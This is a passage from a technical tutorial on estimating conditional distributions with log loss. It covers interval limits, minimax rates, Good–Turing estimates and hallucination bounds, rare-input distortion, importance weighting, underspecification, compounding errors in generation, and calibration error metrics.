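The proof compares two ways of generating the data. In the simplest case, the first sets p(1|x) = 0.5 at every input, and the second flips a coin for each input and sets p(1|x) to 0.5 + ε on heads and 0.5 − ε on tails. Averaged over the coin, an input that appears once still gets a positive label half the time. The two differ only when an input repeats, because under the second, two labels for the same input agree with probability (0.5 + ε)² + (0.5 − ε)² = 0.5 + 2ε². With n samples and M possible inputs, about n²/(2M) pairs of samples share an input, so the coin flips add about ε²n²/M agreements, while chance alone shifts the number of agreements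 by about n/√(8M). The extra agreements are therefore hard to distinguish from chance if ε is below roughly 0.6 × M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With 10,000 samples and a million inputs, every p(1|x) could be off by 0.19 in a random direction without being clearly detectable. An interval that has to be valid in both cases can't be much shorter than the largest shift that would go undetected.

Both cases have the same p(x), so knowing p(x) exactly doesn't help to distinguish them. Lee and Barber note that their bound stays the same when p(x) is known. Unlabelled inputs carry information only about p(x), so collecting any number of them doesn't help either.

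Below the threshold, the interval can shrink even when M is far larger than n and most new inputs never occurred in the sample. Lee and Barber start from a fitted model and bound its typical error using the repeated inputs, which are a random selection (a later section covers the statistic). If the inputs are spread fairly evenly, the expected length is at most a constant times the sum of the model's root-mean-square error and M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). The margin around the prediction is the same at every input, so the interval doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. With 10,000 samples, a million inputs and 90% coverage, the constants make the interval run from 0 to 1 even if the model is exactly right. Lee and Barber leave a practical version to future work.

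If x is continuous, no input repeats, the effective support size is infinite, and the interval cannot shrink however large the sample is. For this case, Lee and Barber cite a stronger result from earlier work by Barber and others: a distribution-free interval for p(1|x) must also contain the next label with the stated probability. If p(1|x) = 0.70 everywhere, a 90% interval must then contain both 0 and 1, and so the whole range between them, at least two-thirds of the time. This holds even if the true p(y|x) is smooth, because the guarantee must also hold for distributions that are not smooth.

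If outputs have no known upper or lower limit, even seeing the same input repeatedly doesn't help. An output of ten million that occurs with probability one in a million raises the mean by 10, yet 99% of samples of size 10,000 don't contain it. Lee and Barber prove that a 90% confidence interval for the mean that is valid for all such distributions contains any given number at least 90% of the time. A range for the next output is easier to guarantee, for instance by conformal prediction, because one can count how often held-out outputs fall outside it.

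### What smoothness or a small family buys

Models learn even from inputs that never repeat, because p(y|x) at one input usually resembles p(y|x) at others. How much they gain from this depends on how strong a resemblance one assumes. Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2021) calculate the gain for log loss in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy*. They assume that the true p(y|x) belongs to a known family and study the minimax risk, which is the average KL divergence of the best possible method when both the truth within the family and p(x) are as unfavourable as possible.

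The minimax risk depends on how many distinguishable models the family contains. Let N(ε) be the number of representative models one needs so that every member of the family is within a distance ε of one of them on the sampled inputs. (The distance is the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities.) Restricting the choice to the representatives adds about ε² to the KL divergence, and choosing among them on the basis of n samples adds about ln N(ε)/n. The best ε balances the two:

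ln N(ε) ≈ nε².

In a family with d parameters, ln N(ε) grows like d ln(1/ε), and the minimax risk is about d/n, apart from logarithmic factors. In richer families, ln N(ε) grows like ε^(−r), and the minimax risk is about n^(−2/(r+2)).

Smoothness gives a rate of the second kind. Suppose x has D coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and there is a limit on how fast the class probabilities can change with x. The minimax risk is then about n^(−1/(D+1)). Halving it requires 4 times as much data with one coordinate and 2,048 times as much with ten. If the probabilities also have bounded derivatives up to some order, the rate improves to n^(−s/(D+s)), where s measures smoothness and equals 1 in the basic case. With ten coordinates and s = 10, four times as much data is again enough to halve the risk.

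These rates are slower than the usual ones for squared error because log loss is so sensitive near zero. Predicting 0.02 when the true probability is 0.01 gives about 16 times the KL divergence of predicting 0.51 when the true probability is 0.50.

A family can also be small without being smooth. For example, a spam filter might give one spam probability to messages below a cut-off length and another to longer ones, with the cut-off and both probabilities fitted to the data. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the risk for the family of such filters falls like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the distribution of message lengths. For Poisson regression with a limit on the length of the weight vector, the risk falls at least about as fast as n^(−1/2), even with infinitely many features.

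None of these methods needs an estimate of p(x), but the standard guarantees for joint models give no useful bound if p(x) may be any density on the line. This is another reason to fit p(y|x) directly. To achieve the rates, Bilodeau and colleagues use half of the sample to choose the representatives and mix a uniform share of about 1/n into each. Like add-one counts, the uniform share prevents infinite losses. They then average the representatives, weighting each by its likelihood on the other half. They also show that maximum likelihood can do worse than this method in some natural settings.

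The rates hold only if the family contains the true p(y|x), which we can't confirm from the sample. The coin-flip example is as far from smooth as possible, yet with few repeats its data look just like data from a constant 0.5. Intervals have the same problem. Lee and Barber recall that if the smoothness of the conditional mean is known, one can build an interval that shrinks at a known rate (n^(−1/3) for one coordinate and a bounded slope), but no interval can do this if the smoothness is unknown. A model can therefore be accurate at nearly every input even if no one can prove it from the data alone.

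### How much probability the sample has missed

Smoothness is of no use for a question such as when a particular person was born, because other people's birthdays are no guide to the answer. What the sample does reveal is how often such unseen inputs will turn up. After n independent draws, the expected probability of all inputs outside the sample is

Σₓ p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ.

The expected number of singletons, inputs that occur exactly once, is

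Σₓ n p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing the second expression by n gives the first with n − 1 in place of n, which changes its value by at most 1/n. The share of singletons in the sample is therefore an almost unbiased estimate of the unseen probability. A draw's input is absent from the other n − 1 draws exactly when it is a singleton, so this share is the fraction of draws whose input does not occur among the others. If 200 of 1,000 samples are messages that occur once, about 0.2 of the probability belongs to messages outside the sample.

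I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It requires only that the inputs are drawn independently from p(x). It gives only the total probability of the missing inputs and doesn't identify them or their labels.

### From singletons to false statements

Language models sometimes generate plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the Good–Turing estimate to derive a lower bound on how often this happens after pretraining. In its model of "arbitrary facts", each prompt, such as a request for someone's birthday, has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of the other answers. The training data contain no errors, since each response is either the correct answer or "I don't know".

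If a person is missing from the training data, other people's birthdays give no information about theirs. If "I don't know" never occurs in the data, the prediction q(y|x) with the lowest expected log loss is uniform over 365 dates, and a date sampled from it is wrong with probability 364/365. The true distribution p(y|x) puts all its probability on one date, so the spread in q(y|x) comes entirely from missing knowledge, not from ambiguity in the prompt. If 20% of the training examples are birthdays of people who appear only once, then about 20% of new prompts concern unseen people, and the error rate is about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

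The theorem extends this to every training method. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, is a calibration gap. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as an error rate of at least 20% when 20% of birthday facts occur once, but this is accurate only for very large N. At a million examples, the bound is 0.077 − δ, and at 100 million it is 0.180 − δ.

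The proof turns generation into classification by calling a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/m. If this rule wrongly accepts a fraction a of the false responses, the model generates them with a total probability of at least a, because each has a probability above 1/m. If the rule also wrongly rejects true responses that make up a fraction b of the training distribution, a model without a calibration gap must put the same probability b on rejected responses. Each prompt has only two true responses (the answer and "I don't know"), so at most 2/m of this probability can go to true responses, and the rest goes to false ones. The error rate is therefore at least a + b − 2/m − δ. For an unseen person, the rule can't distinguish the correct date from the others, so it accepts true and false dates at the same rate on average, and a + b is about 1. Averaging over all prompts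 then gives roughly the unseen probability, which the singleton rate estimates.

The calibration gap δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to responses above the threshold. Training on log loss tends to remove this gap, because if δ is not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some common factor and rescaling lowers the loss, and a flexible model can make that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues support this with OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

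The singleton rate counts only prompts with exactly one recorded answer. "I don't know" never counts as an error in this framework, so a model can avoid errors by abstaining, but δ grows if its abstention rate exceeds that of the training data. If 90% of the training responses are answers, a model that always abstains has δ = 0.9, and the bound no longer implies any errors. That model has infinite log loss, however, so training to minimise log loss won't produce it.

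Kalai and colleagues claim that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to match the distribution of text. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise abstains never hallucinates. Further training could teach a model to abstain, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, so a guess always scores at least as well. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with t stated in the instructions, so that answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds t. At t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points.

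### Experiments on singletons and new statements

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier version of the bound, which Kalai and Vempala (2024) had proved for a setting without prompts or abstention. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often records were repeated. As the singleton rate increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

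A slope of one half is consistent with the bound, because miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. But missing facts weren't the only cause of the false records. Once a bigram model reaches the director's name, its predictions no longer depend on the actor, so it can combine parts of different training records. Miao and Kearns found that models with a longer context hallucinated less.

Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce errors by deliberately making models miscalibrated. They fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and, in the last third of training, repeated 5% of the examples ten times. In T5-Small, this cut false statements by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed near its previous level instead of continuing to improve slowly, as it would have without the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition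 reduced it, by 8 to 10%. The repeated examples contain no new facts, and Miao and Kearns attribute the gain to the model's shift towards statements it has learned with high confidence. The method therefore does little for someone who asks about a person absent from the training data.

Because the true distribution is unknown, the proposed method for measuring miscalibration in practice compares the model's probabilities with frequencies in the training sample. This fails for a model that only reproduces its training examples, because such a model matches those frequencies exactly. Its estimated miscalibration is then zero, so the formula puts its error rate at or above the singleton rate, even though it makes no errors. Detecting the model's actual miscalibration would require fresh samples from the same source.

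Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside the training data. Instead of calibration, they assume that true statements are rare and that, given the data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If at most a fraction f of the unseen statements are true, each one is true with probability at most f, so on average at least a fraction 1 − f of the innovation rate falls on false statements. At 95% confidence, this share is at least 1 − f/0.05, which is 98% for f = 1/1,000.

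The size of the training set doesn't appear in this bound. Under these assumptions, a model can avoid hallucinating only by never generating anything new, and giving up calibration helps only if it makes the model generate fewer new statements. Das and Srivastava suggest treating documents that a model can look up as part of the observed data. Fewer statements then count as new, but the model can still go beyond what it retrieves.

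When Das and Srivastava repeated a version of Miao and Kearns's experiment with invented biographical records, every new record was false, so the innovation rate equalled the rate of false records. They then trained models with contexts of one to six words on 2,350 customer reviews. A human judge and four language models assessed whether each generated text could be a review, and the failure rate closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about factual accuracy, because the judges did not assess whether the text was true. Models with such short contexts often produce text that is both new and garbled.

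### Facts that follow a pattern

All these bounds assume that unseen facts cannot be inferred. Miao and Kearns give 17 + 38 = 55 as a counterexample. This sum may occur once in a corpus or never, but a model that has learned addition can still answer it. The singleton rate for sums could be close to 1 while the error rate is close to 0, because the answers to different sums are not independent.

Das and Srivastava adopt a relaxed assumption from Kalai and Vempala, which allows an unseen statement to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. This replaces f by rf in the bound. For the birthdays of unseen people, f = 1/365. With no pattern, r = 1, so on average at least 364/365 of the probability on new statements goes to false ones. If a pattern narrowed every birthday down to twelve dates, r would be about 30, and the share would still be at least 11/12. Sums of two numbers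 between 0 and 999 have 1,999 possible results, so f = 1/1,999. The rule of addition determines the right one, which makes r = 1,999 and the bound zero. A partial pattern therefore weakens the bound only slightly unless it leaves just a few candidates.

Kalai and colleagues attribute errors on facts that do follow a pattern to poor models. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the previous two, so it gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If both prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. More data won't help, but a longer context will. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. If the two models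 had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, missing facts can't explain the difference.

Many facts about people can be partly predicted from other facts. The year someone finished university narrows down their year of birth but doesn't help predict the day. The singleton rate is therefore a better guide to errors about the day than to errors about the year, so it makes sense to apply it to each kind of fact separately.

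We can also test whether a model can infer facts of a given kind by withholding some of them from training and asking for them afterwards. If the model does no better than guessing, the unseen facts are arbitrary for that model, and the singleton rate is a reasonable estimate of its error rate before any training to abstain. If it does much better, the singleton rate is too high an estimate. The result may not carry over to a stronger model, which might find a pattern that the weaker one missed.

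## Inputs that are rare or absent in training

A model can have a low average log loss and be badly wrong about some inputs. The spam filter that gave forged bank letters a spam probability of 0.10 instead of 0.90 had an average loss only 0.0176 nats above the minimum. Whether more data would correct such an error depends on how often the input occurs in training. If forged letters make up 1% of the mail, 10,000 more messages add about 100 of them and the estimate improves, but more of the same mail doesn't help with a kind of message that never occurs in it. If the filter moves to the bank's fraud department, where half of all messages are forged, the same error dominates the average loss.

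### Rare sentences in a language with known probabilities

To measure the error on individual rare inputs, one needs their true probabilities, which nobody has for English. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, therefore built an artificial language. They trained GPT-2-medium, a 2019 language model design with about 350 million parameters, on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated the result as the truth, so that they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They sampled a million sentences from this target, trained new models on them and compared the new models' estimates with the true probabilities on another 500,000 sampled sentences. The new models were GPT-2s of different sizes and an LSTM, an older recurrent design. For a sentence s, the error is

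error(s) = ln q(s) − ln p(s),

which is the sum of the errors in the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

The models gave most test sentences too low a probability. The test sentences are draws from p, so the average of ln p(s) − ln q(s) estimates KL(p ‖ q), which is positive for any imperfect model q. This average underestimation is the model's excess log loss. The experiment is informative because it shows how the error varied from sentence to sentence.

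Rarer sentences had larger errors. Some of this comes from length, because longer sentences are usually rarer and have more tokens to get wrong. LeBrun and colleagues estimated the effect of length by multiplying the average error per token by the number of tokens. Long sentences had larger errors than this estimate, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern. Unfamiliar prefixes don't explain it either, because the models were scoring sentences from the target distribution, not continuing their own text.

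More data reduced the errors without removing them. In a longer run, the models received 500,000 fresh sentences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in all. The errors fell at first and then levelled off, and they remained worst for the rarest sentences. GPT-2-medium's perplexity on held-out sentences (the exponential of the log loss per token) was 21.6, compared with 25.4 after training on the fixed million sentences. GPT-2-large reached 21.3, so a bigger model hardly helped. The target has the same design as GPT-2-medium, so the model family contains the true distribution and approximation error doesn't explain the remaining errors. The experiment doesn't separate estimation error from optimisation error, and a longer or better-tuned run might have reduced the errors further.

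A model's probabilities add up to 1, so if it underestimates the probability of most sentences from the target, it must overestimate that of other strings. To find these, LeBrun and colleagues garbled each test sentence with up to 30 random changes, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, which produced 15 million strings. The model's estimates were about right after a few changes and too high after more. It also overestimated strings of randomly chosen tokens. Among strings that were equally improbable under the target, the model therefore gave too little probability to genuine sentences and too much to garbled ones. This makes a model's probabilities less useful for picking out garbled text. The errors were also larger when the target had lower entropy, which is consistent with the model spreading its probability too evenly.

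The models in these results are small by current standards, since even GPT-2-large has fewer than a billion parameters. LeBrun and colleagues also warn that their target is probably less structured than real English, although they expect this to make the task easier. Later work is similar but does not repeat the test on a large model. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) again used GPT-2-medium as the known target and trained a six-layer network on 400,000 sampled sequences. An objective based on total variation distance, which compares probabilities by their differences instead of their ratios, scored better than maximum likelihood on both quality and coverage. This suggests that part of the distortion comes from the maximum likelihood objective, at least for small models.

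*LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests models on rare words from their own training text, using the small BabyLM corpora. Differences between architectures were sharper on rare words, and training on more words improved performance on them, but the paper leaves open how this changes with larger corpora and models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies how to estimate the probability that a model produces a specific harmful output when that probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper notes that such outputs are almost certain to occur eventually when a model is used at large scale. Its estimates are of probabilities under the model, so they do not show how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

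### When the mix of inputs changes

Covariate shift is a change in the input distribution that leaves p(y|x) as it was. Write p(x) for the distribution of the training inputs and p′(x) for that of the inputs the model will receive in use. The risk in use is

R′(q) = Σₓ p′(x) Σᵧ p(y|x) [ −ln q(y|x) ].

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns this into an average over the training distribution:

R′(q) = Σₓ p(x) w(x) Σᵧ p(y|x) [ −ln q(y|x) ], with w(x) = p′(x)/p(x).

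So importance weighting can estimate R′ from the old sample by multiplying the loss on each pair by w(x). It requires p(x) > 0 wherever p′(x) > 0, because no finite weight can make up for an input that never occurs in training. It also requires the ratio, which one usually has to estimate, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

Large weights are expensive. Suppose a sample contains 990 newsletters and 10 forged letters, and the fraud department receives equal numbers of both. Each newsletter gets a weight of 0.5/0.99 = 0.505, and each forged letter gets 0.5/0.01 = 50. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average, is

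(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (990 × 0.505² + 10 × 50²) ≈ 40,

if the loss is about equally noisy on both kinds of message. The ten forged letters account for nearly all of the uncertainty, and no number of additional newsletters would raise the figure above 40. Throwing away all but ten newsletters would also balance the sample, but its effective size would then be 20.

Like the weighting by p(x), these weights change the fitted model only if fitting some inputs better means fitting others worse. Under the new weights, the filter that must give every message the same probability changes that probability from 0.702 to 0.80, and its expected loss in the fraud department falls from 0.057 to 0.032 nats above the minimum. The usual argument for importance weighting assumes a model family limited in this way. Byrd and Lipton (2018) point out in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep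 Learning?* that a large network can often fit every training label, so it has no training errors for the weights to balance.

Byrd and Lipton trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 5,000 images per class and relative class weights from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared. Networks with different weights agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change this result, because the networks could still memorise them all.

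The reason is that no finite weights minimise log loss on separable data. When the network gives a training label large log-odds m, the loss on that example is close to e^(−m). Multiplying the loss by 256 has the same effect as lowering m by ln 256, or about 5.5. That matters when m is about 10 but is negligible when m is in the thousands, and without a penalty m keeps growing. Linear models converge to the boundary with the widest gap (or margin) between the classes, and that boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on the factors multiplying their losses.

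Anything that keeps the log-odds finite should therefore preserve some effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty (on the squared length of the weight vector) did so, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values, also preserved some effect, for reasons they could not determine. Stopping early does too. When they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect took over 100 passes through the data to fade, and people normally stop after three or four. But the strength of the correction then depends on the stopping time or the penalty, and neither depends on p′(x)/p(x). Removing examples from one class did change the predictions, so it may be worth doing despite the smaller effective sample.

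These experiments weighted classes, as one would if the label frequencies had changed, but the same mechanism should apply to weights on inputs. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains the observation through gradient descent's tendency to find wide margins. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports later findings that, when training stops after finitely many steps, the benefit of weighting depends both on how it changes the margin and on how well it balances the two distributions. If the new mix is unknown, one can instead minimise the loss on the group of inputs where it is highest (see the section on minimax training).

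### Inputs that never occur in training

Log loss places no constraint on predictions where p(x) = 0, so a problem can be underspecified even with unlimited data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study the practical consequences in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training may return different models that do equally well on held-out data, depending on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the examples.

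D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use. As an example of a mismatch, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so the best possible model for those photographs has to use them. Every well-trained copy of the network would then fail in the same way on unmarked skin. With underspecification, a model that works well in both settings exists, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it to others that fit equally well.

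To distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch, one can train several copies of a model that differ only in the seed, confirm that their held-out losses match, and compare them on the kind of inputs that matter in use. If the copies disagree, the procedure is underspecified, and if they all fail in the same way, a structural mismatch is more likely. D'Amour and colleagues ran such comparisons in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and found underspecification in every field.

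They compared the copies using three kinds of stress test. For a spam filter, a stratified test would compute the loss separately for each language or type of sender. A shifted test would use mail from another year or another provider. A contrastive test would change a single detail, such as the bank's name in a forged email, and check whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't. This can reveal a problem that an average over a whole test set would hide.

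Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) argue in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that separately trained networks share a preference for simple features, so they may all learn the same wrong one. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can use either the animal or the background to tell them apart. If all the networks use the background, they will all label a cow in the desert a camel. This shared error looks like a structural mismatch, although a classifier that recognises the animal would fit the training data equally well.

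Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, deliberately makes the models disagree. It trains one network with several output heads and needs unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will be used. Each head minimises log loss on the labelled training data. A second term in the loss penalises the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs, that is, how much one prediction reveals about the other. Penalising agreement would not be enough, because one head could then output the opposite of the other while still relying on the background. These two heads would have the highest possible mutual information, which is ln 2 = 0.693 nats if both labels are equally common. If the unlabelled photographs show each animal on each background equally often, a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background have zero mutual information. A third term keeps each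 head from giving the same label to every new input.

Lee and colleagues choose between the heads by labelling the few new inputs on which the predictions differ most and keeping the head with the highest accuracy. They used 16 labels in most experiments, though one was enough in a test with composite images. Someone can also choose without new labels by inspecting which part of a training image each head relies on.

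The gains were largest where more than one rule fit the training data equally well. In a version of the Waterbirds data set, all waterbirds in the training photographs appear over water and all landbirds over land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using the same kind of labels to choose the better member of the ensemble gave only 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training for disagreement. On tumour scans from a hospital outside the training data, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the next-best method.

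On the standard version of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. A rival method, JTT, reached 81.1% when its settings were tuned using group labels, but only 40.6% when they were tuned on average accuracy. DivDis is therefore most attractive when nobody knows the groups in advance. It also depends on the unlabelled inputs. If they too show cows only on grass, both heads can fit them in the same way, and neither has to learn to recognise the animal.

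Someone who needs probabilities should not simply average the heads. If one head gives the cow in the desert a 0.99 probability of being a cow and the other gives it 0.01, the mean is 0.50, as it might be for an ambiguous photograph, even though this one is unambiguous and a single label would show which head is right. Reporting the two predictions separately shows that the heads disagree.

### A model's own output as input

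A language model creates unfamiliar inputs because it continues prefixes that include its own earlier tokens. Suppose that 99% of the texts in a toy language repeat the token "a" 100 times and the other 1% repeat "b" 100 times. A model with a good memory might still give "b" a probability of 0.0001 after a run of "a". If it samples that "b", the resulting prefix never occurs in training, so log loss does not constrain what the model predicts next.

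The traditional analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a model gets one token in 10,000 wrong on true prefixes. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the expected number of errors is 0.1 if errors don't affect later tokens, but about 50 if every token after the first error is also wrong. In general, the expected number of errors can grow with the square of the text's length.

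Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the outlook is better for log loss if the family contains the true distribution. If the family has N members and the sample contains n texts, the model q with the lowest log loss satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

squared Hellinger distance between q and p over whole texts ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n.

The bound does not include the length of the texts. With ln N = 100, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the squared distance is 0.0021, so the distance is at most 0.046. Any measure of quality that runs from 0 to 1 is then at most 0.046 lower on average for generated texts than for real ones, whether they have ten tokens or 10,000.

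This is easiest to see for a target that always continues a prefix in the same way. Until the model makes its first error, every prefix it is given is a true one. The chance that a generated text contains an error is the chance that the model would make one somewhere along the true text, and log loss on whole texts bounds this chance. An error may ruin everything after it, but the damage is at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

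The guarantee assumes that the family need not grow as texts get longer, which is reasonable for a network that uses the same parameters at every position. Foster and colleagues tested this by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design. Longer episodes did not make the imitation worse for a simulated walker or a player of an Atari game, but they did when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They explain that representing the correct behaviour on the bracket task takes a more complex network as the sequences get longer.

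Errors can grow with length if the model family does not contain the true distribution. In the toy language, for example, a model without memory must give "a" the same probability at every position. Minimising log loss sets that probability to 0.99, the overall frequency of "a".

| Probability of "a" | Log loss per token | Squared Hellinger distance | Generated texts that could be real |
|---|---|---|---|
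| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.80 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 0.092 | 0.02 | 99% |

When the model gives "a" a probability of 0.99, most generated texts mix "a" and "b", which no real text does. At 0.9999, almost every generated text is a valid run of "a", but the log loss is higher. The second model's loss on each "b" text is 921 nats, so these texts account for most of its total loss even though they make up only 1% of the data.

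Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that this can happen in general. In some families, the best member has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the truth, but the member that log loss selects has a squared distance of order ε²H for texts of H tokens, until that distance reaches a constant. More data does not help, because that member minimises the expected loss. They also prove an upper bound for log loss that grows in proportion to H, provided that no model in the family gives a token far too low a probability.

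Changing the loss on individual tokens would not avoid this in every case. Rohatgi and colleagues show that every method that fits the positions one after another has a worst case in which its squared distance is at least proportional to H times the best available. They acknowledge that this result is limited because the best available distance in their construction is only 2^(−H). For 20 tokens, 20 times that distance is about 0.00002, so the theorem doesn't yet show that all such methods must do badly when the error is large enough to matter.

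A method that scores whole texts can avoid the growth. The ρ-estimator compares each candidate model with the strongest alternative and replaces the logarithm with a function that stays between −1 and 1. A "b" text in the toy language then counts for at most 1 instead of hundreds of nats, and the model at 0.9999 is no longer at a disadvantage. But this comparison is impractical for large families of models. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for a simple class of models with fixed features, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant or even proportional to a power of ln H. The proof does not rule out a factor such as the square root of H. With a vocabulary of two tokens, they can reduce the factor to about H divided by any chosen constant, though larger constants require more computation.

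Another approach is to collect labels for the prefixes that the model reaches. In Dagger, an algorithm from imitation learning, the model acts, an expert supplies the correct action at each step, and these labels become new training data. Foster and colleagues prove that no such method always improves on log loss when the model family contains the true distribution and shares its parameters across positions. These methods can still help a great deal in some cases, such as when the expert's first move is hard to imitate but a bad first move is easy to correct. For text, the expert must be able to continue what the model wrote. The people who wrote the training corpus are not available to do this, but a larger model is, if the aim is to train a smaller one to imitate it.

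## Checking a fitted conditional distribution

### Held-out log loss

The easiest check on a fitted model is its average log loss on held-out pairs. This quickly exposes memorised labels, because each confident wrong prediction has a loss of several nats. The average alone is a poor measure of quality, because it combines the entropy of the labels, which does not depend on the model, with the model's KL divergence from the true distribution.

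When two models are scored on the same pairs, the entropy cancels, so the difference between their losses estimates the difference between their average KL divergences. If the second model's expected loss is 0.02 nats lower, the first model's average KL divergence is at least 0.02 nats. The filter that gave forged bank letters a spam probability of 0.10 has an expected loss 0.0176 nats higher than a filter that is right about both kinds of message. After 620 messages, that gap is about two standard errors, although only about six of the messages are forged letters. The comparison can detect the error only because the second filter is right about forged letters.

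Averaging the loss separately for each kind of message takes almost no extra work and doesn't require a competing model. On forged letters, the faulty filter has an average loss of 2.08 nats, whereas always answering 0.5 would give 0.693. But this comparison is possible only if someone has already thought to treat forged letters as a category.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if outputs occur as often as it predicts. Of all the messages to which a filter gives a spam probability of 0.70, for example, 70% should be spam. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two. To estimate it, one sorts held-out predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and computes

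ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × | observed frequency in bin m − mean prediction in bin m |,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. The filter that is wrong about forged letters has an ECE of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The one that gives newsletters 0.61 instead of 0.70 has an ECE of 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.089, eleven times as high, although the two filters have almost the same log loss.

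A model can have an ECE of zero and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose p(1|x) is 0.9 on half of the inputs and 0.1 on the rest, and a model outputs 0.5 everywhere. Half of all labels are positive, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.693 nats per input, 0.37 more than the conditional entropy of 0.325. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can push its ECE towards zero by predicting the overall accuracy. The Brier score does not have this weakness, because it is a proper score.

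Binning can also hide miscalibration. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with labels that are always 1 in the middle half and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a model's predictions rise steadily from 0.495 to 0.505 across the interval. Each input gets a different prediction, and each prediction is off by about 0.5, so the exact ECE is 0.5. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the binned ECE is only 0.0025. A model that outputs 0.5 everywhere has an exact ECE of 0, so moving predictions by at most 0.005 can change the exact ECE from 0 to 0.5.

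Small samples inflate the estimated expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone gives an estimated ECE of about 0.03. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for n predictions from any distribution, adding √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) to the estimate gives an upper bound on the binned ECE that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 predictions and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 0.024. No useful bound of this kind exists for the exact ECE if the model's outputs vary continuously. They also show that replacing each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin guarantees a low exact ECE when the bins hold enough data, while temperature scaling cannot guarantee this.

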